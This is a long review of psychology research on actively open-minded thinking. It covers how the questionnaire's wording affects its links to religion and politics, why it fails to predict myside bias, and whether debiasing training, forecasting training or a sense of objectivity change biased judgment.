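Believing in ghosts may be a mistake, but the belief doesn't show how someone arrived at it. A person may believe in ghosts, or dismiss them, because her grandmother did, without ever thinking about it. Both measures are also questionnaires. If enough people praise evidence and deny reading horoscopes because they know educated people are supposed to, the two measures will correlate even if none of those people ever weighs any evidence.

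Conspiracy theories allow a better test, because some of them are true. Stanovich and Toplak, in *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, surveyed some 680 people about true and false conspiracy claims that investigators have had years to examine. In these preliminary results, AOT correlated at 0.36 with the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Higher scorers believed fewer of the false claims (−0.38) and about as many of the true ones as lower scorers.

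General attitudes of trust or distrust didn't predict accuracy as well. People hostile to the establishment believed more of the true conspiracies but also more of the false ones, and people who readily accepted government claims believed fewer of both. This measure is still based on what people believe, but its questions have right answers, and a person can't score well just by doubting everything.

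### When "belief" means God

Some studies using short questionnaires on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) have found strong negative correlations with religiosity, from −0.58 to −0.70. Taken at face value, these would mean that being devout and being closed-minded overlap heavily. Stanovich and Toplak were suspicious of these results because their own longer questionnaires usually gave correlations between −0.25 and −0.40.

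They traced the difference to statements such as "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence." These made up 50 to 71% of the short questionnaires with the largest correlations, compared with 24 to 30% of the longer ones. A secular person may answer with a trivial belief in mind, while a religious person may think of God and reasonably answer that no new information is likely to change their belief. Stanovich and Toplak admit that everyone who wrote the statements was secular, and that they would probably have noticed the problem sooner if religious people had been scoring higher.

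Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020), in *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, tested the wording of an eight-item questionnaire on 539 Americans. About half answered a version about "beliefs", and the rest answered a version about "opinions", with small changes to two other statements.

| Correlation of AOT with | "Beliefs" version | "Opinions" version |
|---|---|---|
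| Religious belief | −0.42 | −0.20 |
| Traditional moral values | −0.37 | −0.17 |
| Conservative political opinions | −0.55 | −0.36 |
| Paranormal belief | −0.14 | −0.22 |
| Belief in conspiracies | −0.20 | −0.25 |
| Acceptance of scientific claims | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Changing "beliefs" to "opinions" in the scale halved its correlation with religious belief, while its correlations with paranormal belief, conspiracies and science were about the same or slightly stronger. People also scored as more open-minded, with only 20% at or below the midpoint, compared with 43% under the older wording. An employer who used the older wording would therefore mark down religious applicants without predicting anything else better.

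### Why the questionnaire predicts less among Republicans

Pennycook and colleagues ran three studies with a total of 1,692 people, and the results varied considerably depending on who took part. In the first sample, which came from Mechanical Turk and was heavily liberal, AOT correlated at 0.65 with accepting scientific claims, which is unusually high for psychology. The third study used the "opinions" wording with 778 people from a source more representative of the American population, and was large enough to compare participants by political party.

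| Correlation of AOT with | Democrats (302) | Independents (239) | Republicans (223) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in conspiracies | −0.32 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Paranormal belief | −0.33 | −0.15 | −0.14 |
| Acceptance of scientific claims | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Belief in human-caused global warming | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Some psychologists argue that people use their reasoning mainly to defend their own side. If so, Democrats and Republicans who score higher on the open-mindedness questionnaire should disagree more, with high-scoring Democrats more worried about global warming and high-scoring Republicans less worried. Pennycook and colleagues found that scores were clearly linked to opinions in opposite directions for the two parties on only one of ten political issues, capital punishment, and on none of the scientific claims. Mostly, scores predicted opinions less strongly among Republicans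 than among Democrats.

They considered several reasons for this without settling on one. Careless answering seems unlikely, since Republicans' answers were about as consistent as Democrats'. Democrats may be a more varied group, so a questionnaire would find more differences among them. Republicans may also take more of their beliefs from their communities and from authorities they trust, so their attitude to evidence would have less influence on their beliefs.

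Another possibility is that the word "evidence" has come to sound liberal, so some Republicans disagree with the statements because of their wording. That would be a fault in the questionnaire. But scores on bat-and-ball problems, which have no political content, also predicted less among Republicans, even though Republicans solved as many of them as Democrats did.

The choice of outcomes could matter too. Many were political opinions with no agreed right answer, such as whether abortion should be legal, and Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that their own liberal views may have affected which issues they picked. Among Democrats, higher AOT scores also went with doubting that nuclear power is safe and viable (−0.20), although the researchers had counted agreement as the pro-science answer. The questionnaire may therefore partly measure how liberal someone is.

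To test whether the AOT questionnaire only measures liberalism, Stanovich and Toplak asked some 680 people about nine disputed claims that they expected liberals to like. One was that Donald Trump's campaign staged the attempt on his life in July 2024. Another was that most living white Americans are descended from slave owners. Liberals were more likely to believe all nine. AOT scores correlated with liberalism (0.36), but they had no reliable positive correlation with belief in any of the claims and a reliable negative one with five. If the questionnaire only measured liberalism, people with high scores should have been more likely to believe the claims.

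Part of this could reflect a habit of agreeing with everything. Agreeing with several of the AOT statements lowers the score, so a person who agrees with every statement loses points on those and also endorses a lot of sweeping claims. But the same habit should have made low scorers believe more of the true conspiracies, and there was no sign that it did.

### Is it ability under another name?

To check whether AOT predicts performance only because able people score higher on it, researchers calculate a partial correlation, the correlation they would expect among people of equal ability. If A is the AOT score, B is the outcome and C is the ability test, then

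partial r = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²) × (1 − r_BC²))

The numerator subtracts the part of the correlation that ability accounts for, and the denominator adjusts for the variation that ability explains. In the second study by Pennycook and colleagues, the "opinions" version of the AOT scale correlated at 0.39 with accepting scientific claims. Scores on three bat-and-ball problems correlated at 0.19 with AOT and 0.26 with accepting the claims. The formula then gives 0.36, so controlling for these scores hardly changes the correlation.

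However, 70% of the participants got all three problems wrong, so the calculation treats most of them as equally able. Correcting for the short test's unreliability lowers the figure slightly further, to 0.34. A full intelligence test might lower it more. The 17 subtests on which AOT improved prediction are stronger evidence here because they measure errors.

Endorsing rational standards and solving reasoning problems well don't always go together in the same person. *Types of Analytic Thinkers* (Svedholm-Häkkinen, 2025) sorted participants in three studies, the largest with 2,484 people, into groups with similar profiles. One group scored high on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) and on enjoying hard thinking but not on bat-and-ball problems, and another had the opposite pattern. The open-minded group did as well as expected of analytic thinkers on outcomes such as resisting misinformation,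 but the group that was good at the problems did not.

This fits half of what Ståhl and van Prooijen found, that skill without the right attitude offered little protection against unfounded beliefs. But they also found that caring about rationality did little for people without the skill, whereas Svedholm-Häkkinen's open-minded group did well without being especially good at the problems. Perhaps the results differ because accepting that you might be wrong is more useful than wanting to be rational, since people can want to be rational and be sure that they already are.

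### Does endorsing open-mindedness change how people think?

A good education might teach people both to praise open-mindedness and to solve probability problems, so these correlations can't show that one leads to the other.

Dolan (2025), in *A simple cognitive vaccine can make you more resistant to misinformation*, reports an experiment in which a brief message promoting actively open-minded thinking (AOT) made people less likely to believe false information. But such a message may put people on their guard for a few minutes without changing how they usually think. Mendonça and Gonçalves-Sá (2026), in *Improving Misinformation Discernment through Training In Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Overconfidence Reduction*, still describe causal evidence as lacking, and propose training people in AOT to test whether this improves their ability to spot misinformation.

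Pennycook and colleagues doubt that brief interventions can settle the causal question, because people form their beliefs over many years. They would rather measure AOT in adolescents and follow how their beliefs develop. An employer who only wants to predict performance doesn't need to know the cause, but it matters more to anyone who hopes to improve people's reasoning by persuading them to endorse open-mindedness.

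## Does open-mindedness on paper hold up when convictions are at stake?

People who endorse open-mindedness on a questionnaire do better on many reasoning tasks, but they generally seem about as prone as anyone else to myside bias, the tendency to favour evidence for views they care about.

Scores on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) predict how well people avoid most cognitive biases, but not myside bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. Stanovich and Toplak call this a paradox, because avoiding myside bias is the central idea of AOT. They compare it to the blogger Scott Alexander's joke that psychologists have found about fifty biases, of which forty-nine are cute quirks and this one is destroying civilization.

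### What the experiments found

Researchers can measure myside bias by asking people to argue both for and against their own position. For *Associations between myside bias on an informal reasoning task* (2003), Toplak and Stanovich had 112 undergraduates do this on three issues. The students wrote more arguments for their own side, but the size of this imbalance was unrelated to their scores on actively open-minded thinking (AOT). Stanovich et al. (2013) report that it was also unrelated to cognitive ability.

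People may list more arguments for one side only because they know more about it, so in other experiments everyone judges the same evidence. Macpherson and Stanovich used both methods in 2007, and measured actively open-minded thinking (AOT) and enjoyment of hard thinking. Neither measure correlated reliably with bias on either task.

Asking people for both sides of an argument is also a hint that they should be fair. Stanovich and West left out this hint in another 2007 paper. They had more than 1,400 university students rate disputed factual claims, for example about the harm from second-hand smoke, and compared the ratings of smokers and non-smokers. The gap between the two groups, which measures myside bias, was about as large among students with high AOT scores as among those with low ones.

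The results are similar in politics. Eichmeier and Stenhouse (2019) had people in an online survey rate the strength of an argument they disagreed with. Democrats scored higher than Republicans on open-mindedness, but these scores were almost unrelated to how people rated the argument. Guay and Johnston (2022) measured openness and the need for certainty, which are related to AOT but not the same. Neither predicted how strongly people favoured their own side.

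*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments in which people's existing opinions affected their ratings of political arguments more than the quality of the arguments did.

Comparing liberals with conservatives offers an indirect test. Liberals tend to score higher on AOT, so if open-mindedness protected people from myside bias, liberals should show less of it. Ditto and colleagues, who defend their method in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, pooled many experiments and found similar levels of bias in both groups. *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (Kahan, 2013) also found no sign that conservatives were especially prone to it. But AOT correlates with party or ideology at only about 0.2 to 0.3, so any resulting difference in bias would be small and easy to miss.

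The argument-writing study found no link, but it could have missed a weak one, because with 112 students a correlation has to reach about 0.19 before researchers can distinguish it from chance. The evidence against a link is stronger when the studies are taken together, because two separate research groups got the same result using several methods, and the study of unprompted judgments was large.

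### Did open-mindedness widen the divide on climate change?

Kahan and Corbin (2016) reported that liberals and conservatives with high AOT scores disagreed more about climate change than those with low scores. Kahan and Corbin suggested that people use the abilities behind AOT to defend the position their side favours.

Baron (2017), in *Comment on Kahan and Corbin*, replied that this contradicts the definition of AOT, since someone who thinks hard only to defend a favoured view is not being open-minded. He considered whether the questionnaire might also measure another trait that polarises people, or whether conservatives might be open-minded in general but not about global warming. He found neither explanation convincing and argued that part of the result was a floor effect.

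A floor effect arises when many people already give the lowest possible answer. Suppose nearly all conservatives in a survey flatly reject the idea that humans are warming the planet. Their answers have little room to vary with AOT, while liberals' answers can still rise with it. The two sides will be further apart among high scorers than among low scorers, even if no one has used their open-mindedness to defend what they already believed.

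The same pattern can appear without a floor effect. Pennycook and colleagues found that AOT predicted belief in human-caused warming much more strongly among Democrats than among Republicans. High scorers in the two parties would therefore disagree more than low scorers, even though higher scores weren't associated with more doubt in either party.

Stenhouse and colleagues (2018) tested again whether more open-minded people are more polarized and found no reliable sign that they are. So there is little reason to think that open-mindedness increases polarization. But the gap between the two sides was not reliably smaller among high scorers either. One would hope for a smaller gap if open-minded people on both sides were following the same evidence.

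A gap between two people's opinions is also just a rough sign of myside bias, because both can weigh evidence fairly and still end up far apart if they read different newspapers.

### Recent tests

The most informative recent work distinguishes two abilities that are easy to confuse: telling true claims from false ones and treating both sides alike. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) asked 274 American Democrats and Republicans to judge whether 80 news headlines were true. Half of the headlines were false, and the true and false headlines were each split evenly between those favouring Democrats and those favouring Republicans. In a second study, 222 people, mostly British, judged 80 statements about COVID-19 vaccines, half of them favourable to the vaccines.

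For each participant, the researchers calculated how much persuading a claim seemed to need before the participant accepted it:

threshold = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of true claims the person accepted, and F is the share of false claims they accepted. The function z converts each share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 40% becomes about −0.25. A myside score is the person's threshold for claims that go against their views minus their threshold for claims that fit those views.

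Suppose a Democrat accepts 60% of the true pro-Democrat headlines and 40% of the false ones, but 40% of the true pro-Republican headlines and 20% of the false ones. She is about equally good at telling true from false on both sides. But her threshold for accepting a headline is 0 when it is pro-Democrat and 0.55 when it is pro-Republican, so her myside score, the difference between the two, is 0.55. The average score in the political study was 0.66.

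The table shows how these measures correlated with AOT, a questionnaire on intellectual humility (recognizing that one's beliefs might be wrong), and performance on problems like the bat-and-ball one.

| | Telling true from false: politics | Telling true from false: vaccines | Myside bias: politics | Myside bias: vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOT | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.13 | −0.12 |
| Intellectual humility | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.09 | −0.08 |
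| Bat-and-ball problems | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.11 | −0.12 |

People with higher AOT scores were clearly better at telling true claims from false ones. On political headlines they also showed slightly more myside bias, but the link fell to 0.05 once the researchers accounted for party. On vaccines they showed slightly less, though the difference could be due to chance. Hubeny and colleagues tested 15 measures of personality and thinking style in all, and none was reliably linked to myside bias across the two studies.

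Noisy measurement is unlikely to explain why AOT did not predict myside bias. In the political study, the myside scores were at least as reliable as the scores for telling true from false, which AOT did predict (reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.68, where 1 would mean no noise).

Intellectual humility did little better. After the researchers accounted for party, humbler people showed slightly less bias on political headlines (−0.17), but humility was not reliably linked to bias on vaccines. The evidence for humility is stronger in research on what people choose to read. Heterodox Academy, which promotes open debate in universities, describes four studies by Porter and Schumann, in one of which humbler people exposed themselves to a larger share of opposing political views. People may find it easier to look at the other side's case than to judge it by the same standard as their own.

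One small study suggests otherwise. Ban, Mahmud and Osman (2026), in *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts*, used eye-tracking glasses to record where 57 Chinese college students looked as they read the cases for and against genetically modified food. Students looked longer at the passage that supported their view, and afterwards wrote more arguments for their own side. Both tendencies were weaker among students with more developed beliefs about science, such as the belief that scientific claims need evidence and can change.

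The study had so few students that the true link could be much weaker than it appeared. The questionnaire asked specifically about science, and the topic was a scientific one on which many students may not have had deep convictions. A questionnaire that closely matches the subject may predict bias better than one about thinking in general, but testing this would require larger studies on more heated subjects.

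Research on political extremism is more encouraging but doesn't test myside bias directly. Dolan (2026), in *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology*, reports further results from Stanovich and Toplak's survey of 682 Americans. People with higher AOT scores were less likely to endorse political violence, anti-democratic attitudes or left-wing authoritarianism, whereas more liberal people were more likely to endorse all three. But a person can oppose political violence and still accept every study that supports her party without much scrutiny. These measures are also all self-reports.

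### Why convictions might be different

Stanovich and Toplak think the answer lies in the difference between ordinary beliefs and convictions, which have emotion and a sense of self attached. They imagine a planet called Zircan, which is just like Earth except that its roses are always brown. A visitor would accept this without argument. But if she heard that people there consider the left-handed morally inferior, she would refuse to adopt that belief and would probably argue against it. Her belief about roses is an ordinary one, while her belief in equal moral worth is a conviction.

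This would explain why AOT has a better record with belief bias. To reject the invalid argument about roses and water, people only have to set aside their knowledge that roses are alive, which doesn't threaten any of their convictions. Stanovich and Toplak report that people with higher AOT scores do this better, though Mandel and colleagues found no clear link on their single task.

Stanovich and Toplak also argue that belief bias concerns testable beliefs, such as the belief that health care is the second largest item in the US federal budget. They argue that myside bias concerns beliefs that can't be tested because they depend partly on values, such as the belief that Americans spend too much on health care.

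Whether AOT predicts less myside bias seems to depend more on emotional attachment than on testability. The headlines in the study by Hubeny and colleagues were all either true or false, and so were the claims about second-hand smoke, yet people showed myside bias on them and AOT did not predict how much. Attachment fits these results better because people can be attached to views that facts could refute. To confirm this, researchers would have to measure how strongly people hold each view and check whether AOT predicts less bias on the weakly held ones.

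People may also fail to notice anything wrong. In the Linda problem, many people sense a conflict between the tempting answer and the logical one, which gives a careful thinker a reason to reconsider. Someone who reads a claim that suits her may feel no such conflict. This could explain the results for unprompted judgments, but not those from the argument-writing task, where AOT also made no difference even though students were told outright to argue against their own position.

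Myside bias may also depend more on the belief than on the person. Stanovich and Toplak write that people who are very one-sided about one issue tend not to be very one-sided about others, and that some beliefs reliably produce more bias than others in nearly everyone. If so, no general questionnaire could predict myside bias well, because people would have no general tendency toward it.

Baron disputes this, pointing out that it rests on very few studies, most of which were not designed to test it. Several also measured bias as the difference between two scores, which combines the noise in both and makes it hard to see whether the same people are biased on every issue. He thinks Toplak and Stanovich's own argument-writing study shows people being consistent across issues.

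Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, also doubt that open-mindedness is a fixed trait. They asked 600 people in the UK to write three reasons for their own position on Brexit, veganism or COVID-19 vaccines, and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated how much they agreed with each reason, without knowing who had written it. A reason passed the test if people who really held the view agreed with it at least as much as with a typical reason from their own side.

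About 71% of the reasons given about veganism passed, compared with 65% for Brexit and 54% for vaccines. Different people wrote about each topic, so these figures don't show whether the same person would understand opponents on one issue but not another. People who said they often discussed the topic with opponents were no more likely to pass, so how people describe themselves may not predict how well they understand opponents.

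### Do people exempt their own convictions?

Baron's explanation is that people accept the standards in an AOT questionnaire but make exceptions where they are strongly committed. They may, for example, hold different standards for different subjects.

Baron and Streicher, in *Generality of individual differences in actively open-minded thinking*, tested whether people apply such standards across subjects. In four studies of 108 to 166 adults each, participants read about people in situations ranging from a scientist seeking the cause of a disease to someone buying a birthday gift, and said whether those people should look for drawbacks in their favoured option. Participants demanded more care when more was at stake, but those who demanded more than others in one situation generally did so in the others.

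This makes it less likely that people hold different standards for different subjects. But it doesn't test Baron's explanation, because participants said how someone else should think about matters in which they had no stake. Any gaps would appear when people apply the standard to their own convictions. The results of the argument-writing and headline studies are what we would expect if such gaps exist, but they would look the same if the questionnaire failed for some other reason.

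### Is it irrational to favour one's own side?

AOT's failure to predict myside bias would matter less if some of what researchers call bias were good reasoning. When a report contradicts a well-founded view, it can be reasonable to doubt the report.

Suppose Ruth is 90% sure that a tutoring project works, Martin is only 10% sure, and both read an evaluation concluding that it doesn't. Evaluations of this kind reach the right verdict 75% of the time. By the rules of probability, Ruth's confidence that the project works should become

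(0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.75

The numerator is the chance that the project works and the evaluation is mistaken. The denominator adds the chance that the project fails and the evaluation is correct. Ruth should therefore think it 75% likely that the evaluation is wrong. The same calculation for Martin gives about 4%. In a myside experiment, Ruth would appear to dismiss evidence that Martin accepts, although both have used it correctly.

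Ruth still has to lower her confidence from 90% to 75%, and staying at 90% would be biased. It also matters where the 90% came from. Her doubts about the evaluation are reasonable if she has watched twenty similar projects succeed, but if she just likes the people who run the project, the 90% was unjustified and so is the 75% calculated from it. Most experiments don't show where a participant's confidence came from, so it is hard to prove that any one person's myside thinking is irrational.

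Critics have used this point to argue that the experiments in Ditto and colleagues' comparison of liberals and conservatives measured rational updating rather than bias. Ditto and colleagues reject the criticism.

But the argument doesn't explain why actively open-minded thinking (AOT) makes no difference to myside bias. People who welcome evidence against their views should hold those views less firmly, and so have less reason to doubt reports that contradict them. Hubeny and colleagues therefore predicted that people who scored higher on AOT would show less myside bias, but they did not find this.

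Kahan (2017) offers a different defence in *The expressive rationality of inaccurate perceptions*. He accepts that people form inaccurate beliefs when they protect their standing in a group, but denies that this makes them irrational, because people want more from their beliefs than accuracy. For example, one voter's opinion about climate change will not affect the climate, but she might lose friends if she changes it. This defence may work for voters, but it is a poor one for people whose job is to evaluate something they have a stake in, because their employers need accurate judgments.

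### Noticing one-sidedness in other people

AOT scores do predict how well people notice myside bias in others. Baron and High (2019), in *People who endorse actively open-minded thinking (AOT) are sensitive to cues*, found that people who endorse AOT respond to signs of it when they evaluate a source. In later studies, Baron had people rate how trustworthy a source seemed from short statements, some of which showed signs of one-sidedness or unjustified confidence. People who scored higher on a ten-item AOT questionnaire distinguished these statements more sharply from more balanced ones.

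High scorers also apply the standard of open-mindedness when they decide whom to trust, which suggests they aren't only saying what sounds good. This is useful to know about an applicant who will have to read other people's reports. But research on the bias blind spot shows that most people readily recognize bias in others while missing the same bias in themselves, so a person who is good at spotting a one-sided report could still write one.

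People's own opinions may bias even their judgments of others. Baron points out that someone who strongly agrees with a statement may find it perfectly reasonable even if it contains no qualification. If so, high scorers may be quicker to notice one-sidedness in their opponents than in their allies.

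## Does a commitment to objectivity help people correct their biases?

A commitment to objectivity seems to do little by itself to help people correct their biases. Short training sessions have reduced bias in several experiments, but people who profess open-mindedness have not clearly gained more from them than others. Some psychologists argue that feeling objective can make people more biased, though the evidence for this is fragile.

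### Taking advice

Someone who thinks other people are more biased than she is has a reason to ignore their opinions. Scopelliti and colleagues tested whether people with a large bias blind spot take less advice. They showed 178 online workers pictures of 30 household objects, such as a trash can and a doll house, and asked them to guess each object's weight. Participants then saw a guess that supposedly came from another participant, and could revise their own. The researchers calculated

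weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

If Ruth guesses 10 pounds, sees someone else's guess of 20 and settles on 12, she has moved 2 pounds out of a possible 10, so her weight on advice is 0.2. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it completely.

People with small blind spots (one standard deviation below the average) gave advice a weight of 0.22, and people with large ones (one above) gave it 0.16. In Ruth's case, the final guess would be 12.2 pounds with a small blind spot and 11.6 with a large one. Both groups gave the advice much less weight than averaging the two guesses would have, which is 0.5. The result measures how far people moved, so it doesn't show whether those with large blind spots ended up further from the true weight.

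### Who learns from a lesson about bias?

In another experiment, Scopelliti and colleagues randomly assigned 297 people to read a short article about either the fundamental attribution error or an unrelated topic. People make this error when they explain someone's behaviour by personality, even though anyone in the same situation would have acted that way. One example was deciding that someone is an anxious person because she looks frightened before her first bungee jump. Everyone then answered nine questions on which the error was easy to make.

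People who had read an article about the error made about 30% fewer mistakes. The article reliably helped those with blind spot scores below 2.55 but not those with higher scores. Scopelliti and colleagues concluded that a large blind spot may make bias harder to reduce.

Their figures could also mean that people with large blind spots improved less because they had less to learn. Among people who had not read about the error, each extra point on the blind-spot scale went with about 14% fewer mistakes. Among people who had read about it, the size of the blind spot made no difference, so those with large blind spots ended up no worse than anyone else. An employer deciding whom to train would care more about how many mistakes people make afterward than about how much they improve.

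### One session of training

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared two more ambitious kinds of training, a 30-minute video and a computer game lasting about an hour. The video explained three biases, gave examples and suggested ways to avoid them. In the first version of the game, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions that tended to bring out the same biases. After each of the three levels, players learned how biased their decisions had been and did practice problems with immediate feedback.

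The researchers ran two trials in Pittsburgh and randomly assigned people to the game or the video. In the first, 243 people learned about confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits what one already thinks), the fundamental attribution error and the blind spot itself. In the second, 238 people learned about three other biases, including anchoring. The table shows how far average bias fell from its level before training, in units of the typical spread between people.

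| Training | Fall in bias right away | Fall in bias at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Trial 1, game | 1.68 | 1.11 after 8 weeks |
| Trial 1, video | 0.69 | 0.66 after 8 weeks |
| Trial 2, game | 1.74 | 1.16 after 12 weeks |
| Trial 2, video | 1.75 | 1.07 after 12 weeks |

These are large effects for a single session. The game reduced bias scores by 46% in the first trial and 32% in the second, and at follow-up the reductions were still 35% and 24%. Players also improved on kinds of confirmation bias that the game had not covered.

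But neither trial had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice or from knowing what the researchers were looking for. This is a particular problem for the blind spot, since people who have just learned that everyone is biased can lower their score by rating themselves as more biased, even if their judgment hasn't changed. About a fifth of the participants also dropped out before the follow-up, and several of the researchers had helped make the games.

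### A test that students did not see coming

A tougher test of training is whether people use it when nothing reminds them of it. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, offered the first game to graduate business students in Paris, who also had to solve a business case in one of their regular courses. Nobody told the students the two were connected, and some happened to get the case before playing the game.

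The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Each student led a motor racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold day. The potential rewards made racing attractive. A graph of engine failures at different temperatures seemed inconclusive. Only students who compared it with a second graph, of races without failures, could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold.

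Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of the 182 who had. That is about one fewer bad decision for every seven or eight students trained. The effect was not reliably weaker among students who had played more than six weeks earlier, but that group had only 57 students.

Students picked their own training sessions, so the better decision makers may have signed up earlier. Those who had already trained did score slightly higher on problems like the bat-and-ball problem, though the training itself could have caused that. The result held after the researchers controlled for these scores and for grades. It also held among the 50 students who trained within a day before or after the case. But the study covered one decision at one school, and the researchers had not preregistered their analysis.

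In their written explanations, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07). They also gave slightly more arguments against it, but that difference could be due to chance. They seem to have become less inclined to build a case for the attractive option, but not much better at finding objections to it.

The study can't show whether people who care about good judgment benefit more, because all but two of the 318 students on the course volunteered for the training.

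### Four years of forecasting

Forecasting tournaments provide a more direct test of whether open-minded people gain more from training. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four yearly tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a Russian missile test. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to training that took less than an hour.

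The training covered common biases, averaging several estimates, and updating forecasts as news came in. It also taught people to start from a comparison class, a set of similar cases. For example, a forecaster judging in 2003 whether Iraq had nuclear weapons could have started from the share of countries that had them, about 4%.

Trained forecasters had better Brier scores in all four years, by 10 or 11% in the first year (depending on the type of training), 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. In the second year, the average was 0.34 with training and 0.39 without, on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2. The analysis left out people who answered 30 questions or fewer, so the results could be slightly off if training affected how many questions people answered. But random assignment and four similar results make this the strongest evidence that brief training improves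 judgment of real events.

Before the tournaments, participants filled in a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking (AOT). Their AOT scores did not reliably predict accuracy in any of the four years, nor did they predict how much people gained from training. Cognitive ability predicted accuracy, but people with higher ability didn't gain more from training either. In the first year, they gained slightly less from one version of the training.

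Most people who volunteer to forecast world politics for nine months are probably fairly open-minded already, and about two thirds of those who took part in the last two years had done graduate study. Differences in actively open-minded thinking (AOT) might matter more in a more varied group. Even so, people did not need to score especially high on open-mindedness for the training to work.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which lessons they had used in explaining a forecast. Forecasts were more accurate when people said they had used comparison classes, and less accurate when they said they had considered other perspectives. This doesn't show that considering other perspectives does harm, because people may have ticked that box more often on hard questions.

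### Can feeling objective lead to discrimination?

Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen argued in 2007 that a sense of objectivity can increase bias. They asked people to rate a job applicant, and some first answered questions that encouraged them to think of themselves as objective. These people favoured men over women more than the other participants did, especially if they held stereotypes about the sexes or had just had a subtle reminder of them. Uhlmann and Cohen proposed that feeling objective leads people to trust whatever comes to mind, including stereotypes.

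*Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity* (Lindner, Graser and Nosek, 2014) adapted the experiment to age and used a much larger sample of 1,590 people. Participants rated an applicant, aged either 31 or 54, from 1 to 6 for a marketing job at a trendy company. Before rating, one group responded to five statements such as "My decision making is rational and objective," and another responded to statements about being biased, such as "My decision making can be influenced by my personal biases." The rest rated the applicant before seeing any statements.

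| What participants saw first | Applicant aged 31 | Applicant aged 54 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about being objective | 4.23 | 3.95 | 0.28 |
| Statements about being biased | 4.18 | 3.97 | 0.21 |
| No statements | 4.00 | 4.07 | −0.07 |

The first group favoured the younger applicant, as Uhlmann and Cohen's theory predicts. But so did the second group, whose statements were meant to make them humbler. Lindner and colleagues suggest these statements backfired. Only 47% of people agreed even slightly that they could be biased, while 96% agreed that they were objective, so rejecting the statements about bias may have made people feel more objective.

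That is possible, but the researchers thought of it after seeing the results. Answering any questions about how one makes decisions might have had the same effect. To find out, they would have needed another group that first answered questions on an unrelated subject. The statistical evidence is also weaker than reported. The paper gives a probability of 0.001 for a pattern this strong arising by chance, but its test statistic implies about 0.01.

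A closer replication of one of Uhlmann and Cohen's experiments failed. In the original, men with strong stereotypes who had been thinking of themselves as objective rated male applicants higher than female ones. *Effects of self-perceived objectivity on hiring decisions* reports a version that students ran for a psychology course at Hiroshima University in 2016, with male students as participants. The students found no reliable effects. Culture could explain the difference, and a student project is not a decisive test. So far, the original finding has had one ambiguous extension and one failed replication.

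These experiments also changed what was on people's minds for only a few minutes, so they don't show that people with a lasting commitment to objectivity discriminate more.

### Merit and moral licence

Emilio Castilla and Stephen Benard (2010) found something similar when an organisation professes fairness. In three experiments, they asked 445 people with managerial experience to recommend bonuses for employees of a fictional company. When the company's stated values stressed merit, participants recommended a larger bonus for a man than for an equally qualified woman. This result appeared in all three experiments, so it is more reliable than a single finding, but the same team ran all three and the bonuses were hypothetical.

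One possible explanation is moral licensing, the idea that people who have shown themselves to be good feel freer to behave badly. In a 2001 experiment, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller found that people who had just had the chance to reject sexist statements were more willing to say that a job suited a man. By the same logic, a manager whose company prides itself on fairness might worry less about being unfair.

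Moral licensing is itself in doubt. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015) pooled 91 studies and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. But journals are more likely to publish positive results, which inflates the average. Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for this using two methods. One reduced the estimate to 0.18 standard deviations and the other to about zero.

### Knowledge of biases as ammunition

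Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the website LessWrong, makes a different case for harm in his 2007 essay *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*. He argues that the more biases people know about, the more easily they can keep their opinions, because they can find a bias in any argument they dislike without looking as hard for one in arguments they like. For instance, if Ruth knows about overconfidence, she can dismiss any expert who disagrees with her as overconfident.

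Yudkowsky relies on his own observations of people and on a 2006 study by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge. Taber and Lodge found that people who knew a lot about politics were especially prone to attack arguments they disagreed with, and that their views became more extreme after reading both sides. But knowing about politics isn't the same as knowing about biases. The finding about more extreme views is also in doubt, because Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) found no sign in three large experiments that evidence against people's views moved those views further in the opposite direction.

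The training studies provide some evidence against Yudkowsky's argument. If people mainly used what they had learned against others, training should have increased their blind spots. In the Paris study, Sellier and colleagues found that trained students had smaller blind spots, with an average score of 0.88 compared with 1.27, and made a less one-sided case for racing. But the racing decision was hypothetical, and few people have deep convictions about such a decision. Yudkowsky's argument is more plausible for politics or a cherished theory, and none of these studies tested whether training reduces bias about those.

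### Good intentions and good procedures

A person can want to be fair without knowing what to do differently. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment mixed evidence about whether it deters murder. They asked some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to consider at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The second instruction, called "consider the opposite", reduced bias more than the first.

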